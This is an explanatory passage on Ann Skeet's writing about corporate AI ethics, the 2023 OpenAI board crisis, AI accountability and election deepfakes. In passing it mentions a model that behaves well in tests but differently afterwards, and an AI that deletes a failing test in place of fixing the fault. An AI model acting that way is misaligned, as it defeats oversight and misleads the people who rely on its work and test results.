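The best answer to the objection may be that the roadmap makes a commitment harder to abandon. Once ethical requirements are in product specifications, job descriptions and performance reviews, a new chief executive can't drop them without many people noticing. This helps only at companies that have made the commitment. The others would need legal requirements, and the handbook's own principles include a call for governments to promote accountability through regulation. Green has since been more direct, telling Straus that there should be a rule requiring AI tools to identify themselves as AI.

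### Who has used it?

Steve Milligan, a former chief executive of the data storage company Western Digital, writes in his foreword to the handbook that he began as a sceptic and now wishes he had had it when he ran the company. Larry Sonsini, a founding partner of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, praised the handbook in the launch announcement. Neither man says that his organisation had worked through the five stages, so their endorsements are not evidence that it had used the handbook.

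The handbook mentions that Google used Markkula Center resources to shape its thinking on AI. Those resources were the *Ethics in Technology Practice* materials, not the handbook itself, which came out nearly five years after Google wrote about them in 2018. Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce also appear in an appendix, as examples of companies with their own principles and tools.

The Center says it interviewed many companies and did other research with them before publication, which is a reason to think the advice is realistic. One could test whether it works by following companies through all five stages and comparing them with similar companies that did something simpler. Useful measures would include how many products they changed or delayed, how many complaints they received, and whether employees felt able to stop a release.

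Tighe called the handbook a work in progress that would change with feedback from the companies using it. The June 2023 text is the first edition. Santa Clara's library record for *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies* (2023) is dated that August and has a different ISBN, but it describes the same book and doesn't list it as a new edition. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *ITEC Principles*, a web version of the principles, presents the same four layers as a practical tool for governing AI.

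### What it offers on advanced AI

The handbook came out seven months after ChatGPT, which Milligan mentions in his foreword, but its examples are mostly about privacy, discrimination, addictive products and surveillance. Its stages and principles do not cover alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the goals its designers or users intend. They also include no specific plan for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that its developers can no longer control.

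A few principles come close. One is that humans should oversee all machine systems, partly to keep them from "going astray and causing harm". Others call for safe and reliable technology, for decisions that people can interpret, and for development no faster than a company can consider the ethical effects. A developer of advanced AI could use these as headings but would have to supply the technical content itself. Human oversight, for example, is little protection if a model behaves well in tests but differently afterwards, or if its work is too complex for the overseer to judge. The handbook has no tests for such behaviour and sets no level of danger at which a company should stop training a model.

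The roadmap could still help such a developer settle organisational questions before a deadline arrives, such as which test results would block a release, who can enforce that decision, and how the board would hear about a disagreement. This may be most of the help a retailer or bank needs if it buys AI from others, but it is a small part of what a company building the most capable systems has to do.

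Green came closer to the subject of alignment in remarks to the trade publication TechTarget, which the Center posted as *10 Top Resources to Build an Ethical AI Framework*. He said that people had now "created thinkers outside of ourselves" and that these needed ethical guidance.

### *Reclaiming Human Agency*

Green and Tighe worked together again on *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Green edited with the theologian Paul Scherz for the Vatican's AI Research Group. Skeet commented on the manuscript but is not an author. The book follows the group's *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

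Scherz and Green begin with what agency, the capacity to choose and act, means in Catholic thought and whether an AI system can truly have it. They then discuss manipulation, the loss of skills, misinformation and the faster pace of life, and end with ways to limit the damage and design better systems. In his preface, Tighe explains the central distinction between "freedom from" interference and "freedom for" pursuing what is good. Someone whose phone removes every small chore has more of the first kind, but she may have less of the second if she stops learning difficult things and doesn't spend the time she saves with other people.

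The book is openly theological and the handbook is written for managers, but they share some concerns. One of the handbook's specifying principles is that technology should empower people and not mislead or overwhelm them. Another gives anyone subject to an automated decision the right to an explanation from a person. Scherz and Green describe a traveller who is stuck in a loop with an airline's chatbot and knows that a person could solve the problem in minutes. An airline that followed the handbook would have to give her a way to reach a person.

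## What has she argued about AI companies and those who lead them?

In her press articles, Skeet usually judges leaders by asking whose interests they are there to protect. The question comes from her 2017 account of ethical leadership, where she called this staying disciplined in one's role. In November 2023 she applied the question to the crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

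OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving.

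In *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, published in Fortune on 27 November, Skeet (2023) argues that a nonprofit board has a special duty to make sure the organisation meets its mission. Directors therefore have cause to act, she says, if they think the chief executive is failing to do that. She admits that outsiders did not yet know in what way Altman had been less than straightforward.

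OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, "benefits all of humanity". Skeet openly speculates about whether the company was close to building something that met its own definition and whether the board feared the result. She also suggests that the directors may have taken the term more seriously than Altman, who had called it "ridiculous and meaningless" on a podcast days before his dismissal.

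Skeet thinks the mission reads more like a vision statement, but says the board has to see it fulfilled either way. She argues that if the mission implies caution, going slowly is a worthy goal, even though an ordinary start-up would never choose it. She adds that some investors might want to fund that approach.

But the directors also have to keep the organisation going. They hold it in trust for the community it serves, which in this case is everyone, and they must manage its assets prudently. OpenAI describes itself as a research and deployment company, and Skeet points out that it could do neither if most of its staff quit or its funding ran short.

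She then criticises individuals on both sides. One director, Helen Toner, had co-written a paper that seemed critical of OpenAI's approach to safety and complimentary about a competitor. Skeet, who doesn't name Toner, thinks this broke a board member's duty of loyalty, which is to put the organisation's interests before other interests. In Skeet's view, Toner should have resigned first if she felt strongly about publishing.

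Skeet also criticises Altman, who was travelling to set up two other companies. She takes this as some evidence that OpenAI was not his absolute priority. She compares him with Elon Musk, who runs several companies at once, and argues that each company deserves a chief executive who puts it first. She credits Altman with arranging a share sale that would have brought in cash and let employees sell some of their stock. She also writes that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, had asked him to leave because he was too busy elsewhere. Its co-founder Paul Graham disputed this in 2024, saying the firm had only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

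The article is most favourable to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He offered Altman a job, kept working with OpenAI and then supported Altman's return, so Microsoft stood to gain whatever happened. This is an odd result for an article about ethics, but it follows from Skeet's question of whose interests a leader is there to protect. Answering that question shows whether Nadella served Microsoft, but not whether what was good for Microsoft was good for anyone else.

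The headline says that the board "made the right choice" and that between profits and ethics it is "no contest". In the text, Skeet explains why a board in that position could dismiss its chief executive, but she never says outright that this dismissal was right, and she says a lot about the directors' dysfunction. Newspaper and magazine editors often write the headlines, so this one may not be hers. Her sympathy for the board shows at the end, where she writes that it existed to take profit out of the equation and that the employees "may be more profit-oriented". That may be true, but they could also have been loyal to Altman, or angry at a board that had barely explained itself.

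### Did the board defeat its own purpose?

If the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same research at a company with no duty to humanity and no nonprofit board above it. The directors would still have had the mission, but no means of carrying it out. Instead, the company survived and most of the directors lost their seats, which left Altman in a stronger position than before. Skeet reports, but doesn't examine, some directors' view that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That view makes sense only if the research would have stopped or slowed, which Microsoft's offer made unlikely.

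Skeet's own account of a board's duties contains most of this objection. The duty to the mission can justify dismissing a chief executive, but the duty to keep the organisation viable means preparing for the aftermath, for example by having a successor ready and a reason that staff will accept. I think her article best supports the view that the board may well have been right to lose confidence in Altman and still have handled his removal badly.

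Her charge against Toner is weaker. A nonprofit director owes loyalty to the organisation and its purpose, which is different from protecting its management from criticism. If OpenAI exists to make AI benefit everyone, an honest paper about its safety record might serve that purpose. Resigning would also have removed a cautious director from the board. Skeet's argument is stronger if the complaint is that Toner should have raised the matter with her fellow directors first.

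The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but too quickly and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. In a podcast interview that May, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes.

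These accounts count against Skeet's guess about artificial general intelligence but fit her other themes better. A board can't oversee a company if its chief executive withholds information from it, whatever anyone thinks about the speed of research. The start-up fund is the kind of outside interest she worried about.

She had also warned that running a for-profit business inside a nonprofit automatically creates conflicts of interest. OpenAI spent much of the next two years on that problem. It proposed ending the nonprofit's control, then dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and took a stake of about 26 percent, slightly less than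 Microsoft's. The mission still had legal force and public officials willing to defend it, so "no contest" overstates the investors' victory, though they did gain a more ordinary company.

### Who answers for a machine?

On 22 January 2024, two months after the OpenAI article, Skeet published another, more hopeful piece in Fortune, *ChatGPT has revived interest in ethics* (Skeet, 2024). She recalls a lunch five years earlier at which an experienced company director told her that his colleagues would laugh him out of the boardroom if he put ethics on the agenda. After ChatGPT, she writes, directors could no longer treat the subject as a joke.

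She describes an "accountability gap". When a person does something awful, there are usually consequences, and the law sets a minimum standard of behaviour. Nobody can punish a machine in the same way, so people look for a human to blame. She thinks discomfort with this gap explains why people now ask more of machines than of each other. At a training session on AI ethics, a board member said that people expect an AI system to explain its decisions, but many managers never explain why they hired one candidate over another, and nobody asks them to.

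Some of this double standard is justified, because a biased manager affects the people she interviews, while a hiring system with the same bias can affect every applicant to every company that buys it. But according to the headline, it is ironic that people haven't held humans to the same standard. A company that demands reasons from its software could start demanding them from its managers too.

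Her main example is Cruise, a self-driving car company. Its founder, Kyle Vogt (whom she calls Kurt), resigned less than a month after the company suspended all driverless operations following a series of traffic incidents. Skeet counts 12 cars involved in incidents and infers that the industry is developing a much stricter standard than ordinary carmakers face. Her count leaves out the most important facts, which are that in October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street, and that California's regulator suspended the company's permits, accusing it of withholding information about what the car had done. Cruise's fall is therefore better evidence of what happens to a company that isn't open about an accident than of a low tolerance for accidents.

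Skeet describes alignment as creating AI that answers as a human would and also "aligns with the moral values of its creators". The usual meaning is wider and covers any goal the designers or users intend. Many alignment failures have little to do with morality, such as when a programmer asks an AI system to fix a fault and it instead deletes the test that detects the fault. Her description also leaves out users, whose wishes may conflict with the creators'.

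If alignment is tied to the creators' values, an aligned chatbot could also do a great deal of harm. For example, a company that cares mostly about how long people stay online could build a chatbot that serves this priority perfectly. Skeet doesn't discuss this problem in relation to alignment, but she addresses it in her broader work on boards and culture, where she asks whether the people who set the goals have good ones.

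She ends by rejecting the choice between innovation and safety that some people in Silicon Valley present. She thinks the public wants the benefits of new technology within a clear set of standards, which is reasonable. But innovation and safety can still conflict. A company that delays a model for three months of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and her OpenAI article had accepted that a cautious company might be harder to sell to investors. Common standards would help because they would bind the competitor too.

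### Advice to directors and employers

Much of Skeet's practical advice is about what to ask. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What to ask About AI*, which reposts her comments to the magazine Corporate Board Member, she suggests that directors ask where an AI system's training data comes from. She says they can also advise managers to choose a system with an "identifiable training data set".

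This is a good question for a board because directors can ask it without technical knowledge. Suppose a bank wants software to screen loan applications. If the supplier trained it on one region's past lending decisions, the directors can ask whether those decisions were fair and whether the bank's customers are similar to that region's applicants. The advice is harder to follow for general-purpose chatbots, because their makers tend to disclose little about their training data, and a strict rule would exclude many of the most capable systems. A board that knows the data still doesn't know how the software behaves, so the directors would want to see test results as well.

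On 25 May 2026 Skeet posted about the webinar for boards that the Center had held in April with the Silicon Valley Directors Exchange. In *Ethical Culture Under Pressure*, she argues that many directors don't realise how many rules already make them responsible for a company's ethical culture. Besides the federal sentencing guidelines behind her culture self-assessment, she cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accountability, and the New York Stock Exchange's requirements for listed companies.

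The remarks about AI in that post come from her fellow panellists, both company directors. Sue Siegel listed AI among the pressures that show how a company really makes decisions. She advised boards to follow the incentives, look for patterns in internal audits and notice when certain groups of employees quietly leave. James White said that AI was one of several things now testing boards more often and in more varied ways, and he urged directors to visit factories, restaurants or industry conferences to see for themselves. Both were warning directors against depending on what management reports, which Toner says was a problem for OpenAI's board.

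Skeet's most direct advice to employers is about monitoring staff. TechTarget's *AI ethical red flags businesses must avoid* describes how ordinary monitoring, for instance to protect data, can drift into surveillance when AI tools start inferring whether employees are productive or trustworthy. Skeet told the publication that the line is clear and companies reach it early, and that crossing it damages trust, company culture and staff retention. She said companies should ask whether the long-term harm is worth it.

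She doesn't say where acceptable monitoring ends. It might be reasonable to draw the line between recording what employees do and guessing what kind of people they are. A hospital could then log who opened a patient's file, but not score nurses' loyalty from their messages. Her argument also depends on employees being able to leave. Where jobs are scarce, they might stay despite the surveillance, and the objection would have to rest on privacy and dignity instead.

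### From social media to AI regulation

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for endangering children. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child.

In *Technology Leadership Includes a duty to care for our most vulnerable populations*, posted on her blog, Benison, on 20 April, Skeet calls the verdicts evidence of a failure of leadership. She writes that executives had research on how addictive their products were and kept it from the public. In Meta's case, it came out only when the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal documents in 2021. Two more years passed before dozens of states sued.

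Skeet is particularly critical of Meta's defence in Los Angeles, which was that the woman's troubles began with her childhood and not with social media. She calls it "shallow and specious". The defence was at least legally relevant, because a jury has to decide what caused an injury. But her moral point still holds, because a child who has been through trauma needs more protection, and a company that knows such children use its product has more reason to be careful.

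In the post, she wrongly gives the California award as $3 million with a penalty phase to come, when the total was already $6 million. She also refers to companies "found guilty" and to "criminally addictive" platforms, but these were civil cases.

Skeet expects the damage to Meta's reputation to matter more than the money. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Validate Concerns Held by Parents*, she says the companies have taken a hit that will be hard to recover from, although the sums are not onerous for businesses of their size. Her blog post gives some reason for doubt, since she sees Meta's new stock option plan, meant to encourage faster growth, as a signal to customers that the company has learned little from being sued. Matthew Bergman, whose law firm represented the Los Angeles plaintiff, told OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring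 a new era* (2026) that companies will change only if they have to bear the cost of safety themselves. Many similar cases are waiting, so the sums could grow large enough to test his view.

Skeet argues that executives and lawmakers should act on AI now instead of repeating the delay over social media. She writes that early research and reporting indicate that AI use leads to more depression, psychosis and suicide. "Leads to" is strong wording for early evidence, because people who are already unwell may turn to chatbots more. Courts are beginning to consider the question. According to OPB, Bergman's firm has also sued OpenAI and other chatbot makers, alleging that they contributed to mental health crises and suicides. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was working with experts to improve how its chatbot responds to distress.

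Her call for regulation is firmer than some earlier writing on the blog. Santa Clara University's index of posts lists one celebrating the voluntary commitments that leading technology companies made with the White House. By 2026, Skeet blamed lawmakers for failing to pass meaningful rules on social media and argued that good regulation helps young companies by making their responsibilities clear. She doesn't say what an AI law should require. None of the articles, posts and interviews described here discusses the risk of human extinction or the 2026 disputes over safety at the leading AI companies.

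### Political deepfakes

Skeet's most specific writing about AI rules concerns elections. She co-wrote "Voting for Ethics", a non-partisan guide to recognising ethical candidates. In September 2024 she and John Pelissero, then the Center's director of government ethics, adapted parts of it for the Los Angeles Times as *How to avoid AI-enhanced attempts to manipulate the election*. They wanted campaigns to publish policies on how they use AI, so that voters could compare a candidate's promises with her advertisements. They also noted that nobody could enforce the technology companies' own election commitments. Since it was too late for new policies that year, they told voters to check who had paid for a message and look for signs of AI such as missing fingers.

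A year later she was less confident that voters could spot a fake. Salon published *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* (Hurt and Skeet, 2025) on 29 November, and the Center reposted it on 17 December. Skeet wrote it with Davina Hurt, who directs the Center's work on government ethics. They discuss an advertisement from Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, whose campaign used AI to make his opponent, Jon Ossoff, appear to say that he had only seen a farm on Instagram. They argue that such a realistic video of something that never happened is no longer satire, and that voters have "no way to know" it is fabricated.

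The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes now he is one* (2025) reported that the video had a small disclaimer. But people watching on a phone could see it only if they opened the video to full screen and then clicked again to remove the caption.

Hurt and Skeet are sceptical of labels, writing that a disclaimer on a lie "does not undo the lie". Yet they praise California and the European Union for laws that rely heavily on transparency and labelling. These positions are compatible if labels are a minimum, but a clearly labelled falsehood would then need a further rule, which they don't propose. They turn instead to character and public pressure. They want candidates to reject deepfakes, as Ossoff said he would, and voters to reward those who do. They also warn technology executives to expect boycotts and possible legal liability if they do nothing.

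They compare today's videos with the radio broadcasts that dehumanised Tutsis before the Rwandan genocide, though they acknowledge that radio didn't cause the genocide on its own. But a video mocking a senator is very different from a sustained campaign to prepare people for mass killing, and the comparison makes it harder to judge how much harm the videos do.

Their doubts about federal action have held up so far. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reported in September that federal legislation was "essentially nonexistent", while many states required disclosure on potentially deceptive advertisements and were more lenient towards obvious satire. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over labels allegedly missing from an AI advertisement. The candidate replied that the advertisement was satire,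 so officials have to draw the line that Hurt and Skeet describe.
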